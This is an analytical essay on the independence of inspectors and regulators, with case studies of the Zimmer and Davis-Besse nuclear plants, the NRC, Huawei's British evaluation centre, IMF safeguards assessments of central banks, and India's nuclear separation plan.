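The NRC let the utility choose the new structure, but the utility had to explain its choice and get it approved. The reviewer had to compare at least four options, such as strengthening the existing organisation or bringing in an outside company to run quality assurance and report to the chief executive. One option put construction and quality assurance under the same outside company, which would have separated both from the utility's managers but not from each other. Eleven days after the order, the engineering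 company Bechtel offered to carry out the separate audit of the plant's construction and enclosed a statement of its independence from the utility (Bechtel, 1982). That statement was an attestation, which the NRC would still have had to check.

Cincinnati Gas had skimped on quality measures and staff to contain costs, according to Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*. Its two partner utilities, fearing bankruptcy, asked a court who would be liable for the $1.6 billion at stake if the project collapsed. The fine was one eight-thousandth of that sum. By May 1984 Cincinnati Gas had stopped building Zimmer as a nuclear plant, laid off staff and asked to withdraw its licence application, according to a letter from the NRC (1984). The owners later converted the plant to burn coal.

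Zimmer is good evidence for requiring a licence before operation, because a plant of unknown quality never received nuclear fuel for commercial use. It is weaker evidence for routine inspection, because the NRC uncovered the scale of the problem nine years after granting the permit, and only after workers and an outside group had complained.

### Davis-Besse

Zimmer's quality programme was visibly defective. Davis-Besse, another Ohio plant, had a licence, a formal programme and resident inspectors, but still came close to a serious accident. On 7 March 2002 its operator, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's six-inch-thick steel lid. Boric acid in water leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through the steel, probably over several years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained,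 and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

Staff had seen the acid much earlier. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream (2002) that by 1998 the deposits were so thick that staff could not see the metal. He argued that the acid alone should have raised an alarm, because the plant's design requirements did not allow it. Appendix B requires the company to correct such conditions promptly and, if they are significant, to find the cause. FirstEnergy repeatedly misidentified the source of the deposits.

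The GAO did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct because other investigations were under way. In its own analysis in 2002, FirstEnergy blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that regulations required. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the condition of the plant.

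Those statements concerned a request for more time. After another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December 2001 or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but never issued it. According to the campaign group NIRS, the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

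The NRC's Inspector General found that the staff had allowed this delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for what an earlier shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to the trade magazine ENR. The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, strongly objected. In its response, the NRC (2003) called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and argued that the agreement with FirstEnergy had made the order unnecessary.

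The GAO did not determine the staff's motives, but its findings undermined the NRC's defence of the decision. It found that the agency had used guidance meant for licence amendments, had initially concluded that the plant failed several safety factors, and had not documented how it resolved those concerns. The agency took more than a year to provide a rationale. It also underestimated the risk, and even that estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

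The evidence missed in earlier years probably mattered more than the extra six weeks. Resident inspectors knew about acid on the lid and clogged air monitors but did not realise what these meant, so they did not fully inform colleagues who might have understood. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", which led to fewer inspections. Inspectors who are based at the site and have a legal right to enter can still miss a problem if they lack the right expertise or trust the company too much.

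Davis-Besse's operator had resisted closing the plant a few weeks early. The plant then stayed shut until March 2004, and the operator lost about two years of production. The NRC later trained inspectors to detect corrosion and changed its safety culture reviews so that it would recognise sooner when a company was not putting safety first.

### Separating the regulator from the promoter

Criterion I protects quality staff inside a company from commercial pressure. The regulator's staff need similar protection, which Congress tried to provide by separating regulation from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission had both developed reactors and licensed them, so the agency that judged whether a reactor was safe also wanted the technology to succeed. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave regulation to the new NRC and development to an agency that later became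 part of the Department of Energy.

Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made this principle an international commitment. It requires countries to take steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and to give the regulator adequate authority, expertise, money and staff. Countries report on their compliance and question one another at review meetings, but the treaty has no penalty for a government that lets its regulator weaken.

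If the Inspector General was right about Davis-Besse, the NRC's legal separation from the promotion of nuclear power did not stop its staff from worrying about a plant owner's finances. But the separation gave critics a clear standard, because staff at an agency that also promoted nuclear power could have defended concern for the owner's costs as part of their job.

This separation has recently become less clear in the United States. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. According to *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026), the order also directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been removed without cause. The NRC remains separate from the Department of Energy, but its commissioners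 have less freedom to refuse a licence if a president who wants more reactors can dismiss them for displeasing him.

There is a reasonable case for weighing the benefits of nuclear power, since a regulator that counts only risks may block plants that would replace dirtier ones. Congress can set the balance between risks and benefits in law. It is more troubling if the person deciding whether a particular plant is safe also has to show that the agency is helping the industry grow.

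### Streamlined rules

As part of the rewrite, the NRC proposed an optional alternative to Appendix B in July 2026. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes this alternative, called Appendix T. An applicant could use it only for a plant that copies a design already built and operated, without changing the classification, design or construction of the equipment covered by the original's licence. The NRC might then stop inspecting the companies that supply such plants.

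Appendix T would have 11 general criteria covering management, performance and assessment. The NRC explains that the first would require an applicant to define its organisational structure, responsibilities and levels of authority, but does not mention independence from cost and schedule there. The criteria on assessment could still protect that independence. If the final rule does not protect it, an applicant whose construction manager controls the quality staff could satisfy the first criterion by documenting that arrangement clearly.

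The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Appendix B would remain in force for new designs and for applicants who preferred it.

### Why inspectors could check, and the cost

Nuclear regulators have advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A plant stays in one place for decades, so an inspector can work there every day. Much of the evidence is physical, so inspectors at Zimmer could examine welds years after they were made and compare the results with the signed records. The owner also has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions, because it cannot legally run the reactor without a licence.

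The NRC acknowledged in the Zimmer order that its inspectors could not personally verify everything that might affect safety. They had to rely on the utility's quality staff for most of the checking, so a failure of that staff's independence was serious enough to stop construction.

The cost of maintaining certified quality programmes has helped drive suppliers out of the industry, leaving a shortage, according to the trade body NEI (2025), which also blames plant closures and a market that seemed to be shrinking. Critics quoted in the NRC's proposal say that Appendix B is inflexible, predates digital systems and does not match international standards. The NRC estimates that its whole package of changes, which includes Appendix T, would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion before discounting.

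These complaints are more convincing about supplier paperwork than about Criterion I. Certifying every supplier of a pump or valve costs money each time a company enters the market. Having a quality manager report to someone who is not responsible for the construction schedule costs very little until she finds a serious fault, and then most of the expense is the repair.

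## Huawei's evaluation centre and access to British telecoms networks

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, employed the people who checked its equipment in Britain, just as American nuclear plants employ their own quality staff. From 2010 it paid for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff searched its products for weaknesses and reported to the British government. Outside auditors examined the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and repeatedly found no major concern. Yet from 2018 the board that supervised the centre could give only limited assurance about the equipment.

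### Why Britain wanted the centre

Huawei entered the British market through BT's £10 billion network upgrade. BT told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested and signed a contract with the company in 2005, but officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Officials knew the government had the legal power to intervene but judged that the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using it would be too serious.

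The security concern was that the Chinese state might exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to intercept or disrupt communications. Even an unintentional programming mistake could have given a hostile state access. A former officer of the People's Liberation Army founded Huawei, but the company denied direct links with the Chinese government or military.

As other British operators began to buy from Huawei, the government raised its concerns with the company and suggested an evaluation centre. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under a written agreement. Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a good reputation in Britain could help it win contracts in countries that were more suspicious of it.

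Market access was only loosely tied to the centre. Operators could choose whether to use it, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought Huawei products did. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described reliance on operators' contracts as "the most fragile part" of its strategy.

### Huawei's employees, GCHQ's vetting

Huawei employed the centre's staff and paid all its costs. GCHQ sponsored their security clearances, which had to be at the level required of intelligence officers, and only British nationals could apply. These requirements slowed recruitment. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* records 359 applications between April and December 2015. Nine applicants accepted offers, and one of them withdrew before starting.

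The centre's staff could examine Huawei's hardware and source code, question its engineers and track known faults in its internal database. They tested some products in isolation. For others they built a copy of an operator's network, often with the operator's own settings, and attacked the equipment as an intruder might. But Huawei only began to release all the code they needed in March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened.

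The Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves". Its members had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre with Huawei's money, and they strongly recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. If that proved impossible, they wanted GCHQ to supervise and audit the centre's work, and the government to help select its staff.

GCHQ defended the arrangement on two grounds. The first was that the centre's director had spent 40 years at GCHQ and was the only person at the centre with management links to China. The second was that Huawei's engineers in China paid more attention to colleagues than they would to outside contractors. The committee accepted that this attention might improve Huawei's engineering, but replied that it did nothing to protect Britain from weaknesses inserted on purpose.

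Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, reviewed the dispute and agreed with GCHQ that Huawei should employ the centre's staff. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) argues that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for anyone who was not an employee. Darroch also feared that taxpayers might be liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. His case is stronger than GCHQ's original one, since an independent inspector who cannot see a supplier's code is of little use. He agreed with the committee that supervision was too informal, and recommended a supervisory board and a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

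### The Oversight Board

The board began work in early 2014. Ciaran Martin, a senior GCHQ official, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Other members came from government departments, Huawei, the centre, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

Huawei kept considerable influence over who ran and audited the centre. Its deputy chair had to agree to the choice of auditor, although the government paid for the audit. GCHQ led senior appointments, but it and Huawei had to choose the candidate unanimously, according to terms included in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). When David Pollington of Microsoft won the competition to become director, he travelled to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen for the company to ratify his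 appointment. Either side could therefore block a director it distrusted, so an engineer with a record of embarrassing Huawei might have struggled to get the job.

### What the auditors examined

The accounting firm Ernst & Young conducted the audits. Its staff tested whether Huawei could exert undue influence over six areas:

- finance and budgeting;
- personnel;
- purchasing;
- the choice and timing of evaluations;
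- cooperation from the rest of Huawei;
- the reporting of results.

The auditors first agreed the scope and the controls they would test. They then held a rehearsal, which gave the centre a chance to fix problems before the full audit at the end of the year. They looked for evidence such as approval emails and compared the dates of requests to Huawei with the dates of its replies. A rehearsal is a good way to improve a centre's procedures, but it also gives managers time to tidy their records, so the final result may be better than an unannounced visit would have produced.

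The board excluded the staff's technical competence, which GCHQ reviewed separately, from Ernst & Young's later audits. It also excluded the question of whether the whole arrangement was a suitable way to manage the risk. The table gives the main findings of three audits, including the one in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

| Board's report | Weaknesses, all rated low | Board's conclusion about the risk from Huawei |
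|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Some staff still awaiting clearance; bonuses calculated by Huawei UK; budget approvals undocumented | Sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Evaluation plan not approved by the board; some late deliveries from Huawei; director's bonus set by Huawei UK's chief executive; GCHQ unable to receive encrypted reports for over four months | Sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | No record that GCHQ's cyber security arm had approved the evaluation plan; budget approvals incomplete | Only limited assurance |

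The 2017 audit had also found that the approval of the evaluation plan was missing. Without a record of the approved version, it would have been harder to show that Huawei had not changed the plan, though the missing email does not prove that it had.

The findings about bonuses are more serious. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in January 2013 that technical staff were "managed entirely within the Cell", its name for the centre, and that no Chinese national had a say in their bonuses. Less than two years later, the auditors found that Huawei UK's senior managers calculated those bonuses and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only afterwards. The centre's managers then gained the right to review the bonuses.

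The director's bonus, a large part of his pay, remained at the discretion of Huawei UK's chief executive. The auditors warned that Huawei could use it to influence his behaviour, but the board accepted the risk as reasonable. GCHQ had some influence in the other direction, because nobody could keep a job at the centre without a security clearance. Even so, "low" is a generous rating for a weakness that let Huawei reward or punish the head of the centre inspecting it. It would have been easy to have the board's chair approve the bonus.

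The auditors also took the centre's overall budget as given, so they checked whether Huawei interfered with spending but not whether it provided enough money. There is little sign that Huawei underfunded the centre. Its staff grew from 25 in 2014 to 30 by early 2016, with funding for seven more, and Huawei agreed to pay for a larger building.

### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler converts it into a binary, which the equipment runs. The centre mostly looked for flaws in the source code. To show that its findings applied to British networks, it also had to establish "binary equivalence", which in principle takes three steps:

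1. Huawei supplies the complete source code for a product.
2. The centre compiles the code itself, with the same tools and settings that Huawei used.
3. The centre compares its binary with the one on the operator's equipment.

If a binary built from the inspected source code matches the deployed one, the inspectors have examined the right code. This check works only if the same source code produces the same binary each time. Otherwise, a mismatch could come from a disorderly build process or a hidden change, and the inspectors cannot tell which.

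In 2016 the board thought the centre's early work on this was promising. By the board's 2017 report, the centre had found that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code in its archives, and that Huawei's developers could not build a product consistently. The board still concluded that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated", according to the government's summary of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

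Huawei delivered the source code again by December 2017, three months ahead of schedule, and every new package contained more code than before. The second problem was harder to fix. Huawei's developers analysed four products from different parts of its range and found the same failure in all four. After much work with the centre, they could build one of them consistently, but no British operator had yet installed that version. The board expected the work on all products to last until mid-2020.

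A visit to Shenzhen in September 2017 also showed that Huawei did not properly control some security-critical software it had bought or copied from others. Support for some of that software would end in 2020, although Huawei planned to support many products containing it for longer. The inspectors could report this, but operators would still have equipment that no longer received security fixes.

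For these reasons, the board moved to limited assurance in July 2018. Problems with code quality continued the following year. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, and adds that the board did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. According to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*, the same hardware could run different builds in different parts of a network, so some equipment might lack security fixes that other equipment had.

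### Independent inspectors and uncertain equipment

The 2018 report contained a clean audit of the centre's independence and a warning about the equipment, and both conclusions were reasonable. Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's headquarters could improperly influence the inspectors. To vouch for the equipment, the board also needed competent inspectors, complete code, proof that operators were running that code, and a supplier that corrected faults. The board rated the inspectors' expertise as world class and blamed Huawei's engineering for the remaining doubt.

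Independence still matters. Inspectors under headquarters' control could have kept quiet about the failed builds or blamed their own tools. Instead they exposed a fault across Huawei's product lines, and the board, which included Huawei executives, unanimously agreed the report. These actions are better evidence of independence than a file of approval emails.

The incomplete source code was a technical problem, but it also meant that headquarters controlled what the inspectors saw, which is one of the dimensions of separation. The audit's terms of reference covered whether the centre received the code it needed, but in 2018 the auditors' only criticism of Huawei's deliveries was that four requests for hardware had taken longer than the target of 12 weeks. An accountant can check delivery times but would need an engineer's help to notice that part of a delivery is missing, so an audit of independence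 should include someone who can compare what the inspectors received with what the company holds.

The centre also could not stop a deployment. It reported to operators, who decided what to do. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite the problems the centre had found, expecting to upgrade to a version that the centre would evaluate. A year later it had not upgraded. The board's published terms of reference set no consequence if assurance fell short, so the move to limited assurance did not automatically restrict what anyone could buy.

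Huawei interpreted the record much more favourably. In Huawei (2019), a response to that year's report, rotating chairman Guo Ping claimed that the board had confirmed there were no "backdoors", or hidden ways into the company's equipment. He also cited Huawei's openness and set out a timetable for reforming its engineering. Huawei had been open, since the public knew about these defects largely because it had let inspectors look for them. No comparable public reports exist for its main rivals, so the findings cannot show that Huawei's products were worse than theirs.

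The board said it did not believe state interference had caused the defects it found, but it could not rule out a backdoor in code it had been unable to match to the equipment in use. The claim about backdoors therefore goes too far. The board also doubted Huawei's plans for reform. In its 2019 conclusions, reproduced in a consumer forum post titled *Huawei cyber vulnerabilities*, it demanded "sustained evidence" of better engineering, which the centre and the government would have to verify.

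### The 2020 removal from 5G

In January 2020, the government allowed Huawei into Britain's 5G networks, although two reports had given only limited assurance. It classed the company as a high-risk vendor, kept it out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. Ministers evidently thought they could manage the known defects by limiting where operators used the equipment.

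In May 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions, requiring chipmakers outside the United States to get a licence before using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that now dealt with Huawei, studied the effects and advised ministers. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for digital policy, announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government reasoned that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the security of future products.

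The timing suggests that the sanctions were decisive, because ministers already knew about the engineering defects in January, when they chose a cap over a ban. Political pressure also played a part. The Trump administration was pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and a group of Conservative MPs had rebelled over the issue in March. The public record does not show whether the sanctions would have been enough without that pressure.

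The centre's findings probably mattered as background. Officials faced a change of components at a company whose existing software they could not fully verify. If the inspectors had been able to match every build to its source code, officials might have been more confident that they could check products with new chips.

The board's next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), covers 2019 and came out in September, after the decision. Its foreword attributes the delay to the pandemic and continuing analysis of the US sanctions. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, Ernst & Young again had no major concern about the centre's independence, the inspectors had become more capable, and the board could still give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment.

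Huawei called the July decision disappointing and said it was about American trade policy, not security. The sequence of events supports Huawei's account of what prompted the ban. But the sanctions also created a security problem, because they forced Huawei to change the products that the centre was still learning to verify.

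## Assistance tied to separation: IMF loans and India's nuclear programme

Lenders and foreign suppliers can withhold money or goods until a country reorganises its institutions. They cannot order the change, whereas Britain could order its telecoms operators to stop buying from Huawei. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, examines whether a borrower's central bank has independent auditors and enough freedom from the government. In 2008 nuclear suppliers opened trade with India after it promised to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities. In both cases, the recipient could start to benefit before finishing the changes.

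### How borrowers misled the IMF

The IMF pays out most loans in instalments. Before each one, the borrower must meet targets, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves. The IMF checks this mainly by using the borrower's own figures. GAO's *International Monetary Fund* (2000) explains that the IMF had traditionally trusted its members to report accurately. It did not usually check a central bank's financial controls, as a commercial lender would with a private borrower. It also could not trace the money after lending it, because a loan goes into the country's general reserves and mixes with other funds.

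In the late 1990s several borrowers abused that trust. According to an IMF statement, Ukraine appeared to have received three payments in 1997 and 1998 that the IMF would not have made if it had known the true state of Ukraine's reserves. *Misreporting to IMF Highlights Lapses* (2000), a press release from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, also names the central banks of Russia and Pakistan. GAO counted more than a dozen cases in which borrowers had obtained money they might not have been entitled to. The accounting firms that investigated some of these cases confirmed the false reports but found no evidence that anyone had misappropriated the loans.

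Dunphy (2000) reported for the Associated Press that members of Congress were angry that the IMF had not discovered the problem sooner. In March 2000 the IMF's board decided to examine the central bank of every country that received a new loan programme, to make misuse and misreporting less likely. But the IMF conceded in *Strengthening Safeguards on the Use of Fund Resources and Misreporting of Information* (2000) that the new measures might not prevent misreporting, particularly if it was intentional.

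### Safeguards assessments

The IMF calls these examinations safeguards assessments. Under the original plan, the central bank first sent in documents about its controls and audits. If those were inadequate, a team visited the bank and proposed ways to fix any weaknesses. IMF staff led the team, which included experts from other central banks and private accounting firms. By June 2026 the IMF had completed 416 assessments. Of these, 27 were shorter reviews of the external audit alone, for countries whose loans predated the policy.

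Assessors originally looked at five areas, and the IMF added governance as a sixth in 2022. The table gives some results from the IMF's *Safeguards Assessment* (2025), which covers 44 assessments between May 2022 and April 2025.

| Area | What the assessors found |
|---|---|
| Governance | Five banks had no audit committee; some boards included government officials or lacked an independent majority |
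| External audit | All but one bank had audits that followed international standards |
| Legal structure and autonomy | Most banks needed comprehensive changes to their laws; eight had sent amendments to parliament or seen them passed |
| Financial reporting | Nearly 80 percent used international accounting standards fully or in part |
| Internal audit | Many teams lacked staff and expertise; in some cases their independence was in doubt |
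| Internal controls | 16 assessments found weaknesses in how banks compiled the figures they sent to the IMF |

The banks did best on external audit and worst on the areas that resemble institutional separation. A central bank can hire a reputable audit firm within months, but it may need a new law to remove government officials from its board or limit the governor's power. The politicians who would have to pass that law may benefit from a compliant central bank.

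Before 2022, assessors covered governance mainly as part of internal controls. They now also study how the board, audit committee and senior managers make decisions in practice. By April 2025 the IMF had tried this approach in ten assessments. It found decision-making collaborative and well structured at more than half of the banks assessed, but also criticised the concentration of power in governors' hands.

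The full reports are confidential. Even the IMF's board normally gets only a summary, and the IMF needs the central bank's consent before it shares a report with the World Bank. Confidentiality probably makes central bankers more candid, since a published account of weak controls could frighten investors. It also prevents outsiders from comparing an assessment's findings with what the bank did next, though they can learn that the assessment took place.

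### Timing and compliance

GAO reported in 2000 that the IMF would make borrowers fix critical weaknesses before it paid out any money. The current timetable is looser. For an ordinary loan programme, staff should in principle finish assessing the country's central bank before the board approves the loan, but they have until the programme's first review. The country can therefore receive its first instalment before the IMF knows whether the bank is sound.

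For an emergency loan, the country only has to promise to undergo an assessment, hand over its latest audit reports and let its auditors talk to IMF staff. The assessment normally takes place before the country's next loan. Postponing the assessment is reasonable after an earthquake or at the start of a pandemic, when a delay of several months could do more harm than a badly run central bank. But the IMF acknowledges that many emergency loans were not immediately followed by a full programme, which reduced its ability to insist on reforms.

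After an assessment, the IMF monitors the central bank for as long as the country owes the IMF money. Each year the bank must send the IMF its audited accounts and the auditors' private letters about its controls. In April 2025 the IMF was monitoring 86 central banks. The division responsible, which also carried out the assessments, had 14 professional staff and three managers.

Central banks implemented only 44 percent of the IMF recommendations issued and due between May 2022 and April 2025, down from 69 percent in the period before the 2022 review. The IMF blames slow legal reforms, limited capacity in poor countries and loan programmes that had gone off track.

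The figure somewhat understates compliance, because it counts a recommendation as implemented only if the IMF issued it and the country carried it out within the same three years. A good law that took four years to pass would count as a failure. The rate since 2000 is much higher, at 80 percent. However, the IMF excludes a recommendation if the country repays its loan before implementing it, so this long-term figure may overstate compliance.

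Central banks implemented 11 of the 30 due recommendations that the IMF had attached to loan conditions or written commitments, or 37 percent, compared with 45 percent of the others. The sample is small, and the IMF may reserve formal conditions for the hardest reforms. In the previous period, however, they implemented 82 percent of conditions and commitments and 68 percent of the others. Loan conditions can evidently produce results, but mostly while the borrower still expects the next payment.

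The IMF's 2022 review concluded that the policy had served the IMF well. An outside panel contributed to the review, and its report, the IMF's *Safeguards Assessments Policy* (2022), drew on discussions with central banks and others. According to Business Daily's *IMF review seeks better central bank governance* (2023), the panel's chair was Mohammed Nyaoga, who also chaired Kenya's central bank. The IMF had assessed that bank in 2019 and did so again in 2025. Nyaoga knew the process from a central bank's side, but as chair of an institution subject to the policy, he was not a fully independent judge of it.

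The IMF also reports finding no new case of misreported central bank data between May 2022 and April 2025. The assessments may have helped, since staff corrected 11 loan agreements whose definitions would have produced misleading figures. But false figures can go undetected for years, as they did in Malawi.

### Malawi's reserves

The IMF assessed Malawi's central bank, the Reserve Bank of Malawi, in 2018 and approved a three-year loan programme the same year. The bank overstated its reserves for June and December 2018 and for June 2019, as Phiri reported for Reuters. It had counted deposits it had already pledged and assets it held only through short-term swaps. An Ernst & Young audit later found that the bank had also left out large foreign loans between 2018 and 2021 and had no policy for preparing the figures, according to The Nation's *Audit exposes DPP, Tonse govts fiscal flaws*.

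Malawi would normally have had to repay the IMF. The IMF's directors wanted to resolve the case before they agreed to a new programme, and they waited for a special audit of the reserves, which was finished in June 2022. That November they granted a waiver, which saved Malawi about $58.7 million, according to The Nation's *IMF grants Malawi K58bn waiver on misreporting case*. To justify the waiver, the IMF cited the audit, better reporting and the dismissal of the central bank's former governor in July 2020.

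In November 2023 the IMF approved a new loan to Malawi of about $175 million and paid about $35 million immediately, with further payments dependent on reviews (IMF 2023). The programme ended automatically on 14 May 2025 because 18 months had passed without a completed review, according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Malawi*. Malawi therefore lost access to most of the money.

Automatic expiry is useful because nobody at the IMF had to make an unpopular decision to stop lending to Malawi. But the rule applied to the whole programme, so Malawi's case does not show that the IMF would have stopped lending over the central bank's independence alone.

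Reforms at Malawi's central bank were slow even while the loan was in force. In 2025 IMF staff reported little progress on the recommendations from a 2024 assessment. The bank still needed better internal auditors and tighter controls on its lending. Parliament had not yet passed changes to the central bank law that followed a 2021 assessment, including a stronger procedure for appointing outside directors. In July 2025 the IMF's board called on Malawi to implement the recommendations in full (IMF 2025). Malawi has since sought another loan programme, according to The Nation.

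Malawi's central bank also shows how a legal barrier can be too narrow. Since 2015 the law has limited the bank's direct advances to the government to 10 percent of the previous year's revenue, and the government must repay them by the end of the financial year. But the bank can also buy government securities from commercial banks, which gives those banks more cash to lend to the government. IMF staff advised the central bank to stop using such purchases to finance the government. An inspector who checked only the limit on direct advances would have missed these purchases.

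### India's separation plan

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so suppliers' rules largely shut it out of the international nuclear trade. Those rules required an importing country without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. Nuclear safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect any diversion of civil material to weapons. India would not accept safeguards on its weapons programme.

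In March 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a compromise. India would put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards, representing about 65 percent of its nuclear output, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Six of the 14 were already covered by older agreements, so the deal added eight. In return, the United States would change its law and seek an exception for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate rules on nuclear exports.

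This plan separated facilities and materials by purpose, but it did not create a separate safety function or give anyone at an Indian reactor new authority to object to an unsafe decision. An IAEA inspector could confirm that fuel had not gone to a weapons plant without learning whether the reactor's managers listened to their safety staff.

Separating the facilities was difficult because India's civil and military programmes had grown up together. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) describes the weapons programme as an offshoot of research on nuclear power, "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". India decided which facilities were civil, and the ministry calls the choice "solely an Indian determination". One criterion, in the text reproduced by Outlook India, excluded any facility in a larger hub of strategic significance, so a civil laboratory could stay outside safeguards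 because of where it was.

India received the main benefit before it carried out most of the separation:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | India and the United States announce the separation plan |
| August 2008 | The IAEA's board approves India's safeguards agreement |
| September 2008 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group grants India a waiver |
| October 2009 | India formally notifies the IAEA of the plan and begins to add reactors |
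| 2014 | India adds the last two of the 14 reactors and ratifies an additional protocol |

India notified the IAEA of its separation plan almost 14 months after the IAEA board's approval, according to Rediff's *India notifies separation plan to IAEA* (2009). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power* (2014) recounts that India promised in 2006 to negotiate an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear activities. India's version is narrower than the standard one for countries without nuclear weapons.

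India kept its promise on the number of reactors, but the inspectors' powers are limited. Under the agreement, reposted as *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (2008), the IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and inspectors cannot direct a facility's staff. These limits are sensible for inspectors who account for nuclear material, but they would leave someone who needed to halt dangerous work with too little power.

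### Did imported fuel help India make weapons?

Supporters of the deal argued that without it, most of India's reactors would remain uninspected. India already had nuclear weapons and was not going to give them up, so they saw safeguards on eight more reactors as a real gain. They also argued that imported fuel would help a fast-growing country generate electricity while burning less coal.

Critics of the deal objected that it rewarded a country that had built weapons outside the treaty, and that other governments might expect the same treatment. The Congressional Research Service noted that US and international standards at the time accepted only comprehensive safeguards as enough assurance that nuclear trade would not help a country make weapons. The Bush administration was therefore asking Congress to accept less assurance than those standards required. The Service also reported that experts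 thought the plan's credibility depended on the types of facilities under safeguards as well as their number, because some facilities and processes are more likely to contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The most serious criticism was that uranium imports could expand India's capacity to make nuclear weapons. India's power stations and weapons programme both needed its limited domestic uranium. If India ran civil reactors on imported fuel, it could use more of its own uranium to make plutonium for bombs. This could happen even if every shipment went where India had promised and inspectors found no violations.

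Supporters replied that weapons need far less uranium than a fleet of power stations. They argued that India already had enough for the arsenal it wanted, and that the shortage was limiting electricity generation instead. This is a good reply to the claim that the deal caused a build-up, but it does not refute the narrower claim that imports gave India more room to expand its arsenal. IAEA inspectors cannot determine whether India did so, because its weapons facilities are outside safeguards.

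The IMF has the same difficulty with loans. A borrower can spend a loan on imports, as agreed, and use the dollars this frees up for something the IMF would never have financed. When a resource is interchangeable, a condition on how the recipient uses the supplier's share does little to restrict the recipient's total activity. The supplier would need limits on the activity itself, which India refused to accept for its weapons programme.

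### The supplier's reasons to continue

A lender or supplier usually has its own reasons to keep helping. When the IMF considered Malawi's waiver in 2022, the country was short of foreign currency and drivers were queuing at petrol stations that had run out of fuel. A month earlier, IMF staff had provisionally agreed to provide up to $88.3 million in emergency finance. Refusing the waiver would have hurt people who had nothing to do with the false figures. In nuclear plant licensing, by contrast, a regulator that stops an unfinished project mainly hurts the company responsible.

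The United States wanted closer ties with India as well as nuclear sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush had promised to persuade Congress and America's allies to make the necessary exceptions. That made it hard for his administration to judge the separation plan impartially, since finding it inadequate would have blocked the administration's own policy. A supplier that is also a political sponsor needs someone else to assess whether the recipient has met the condition.

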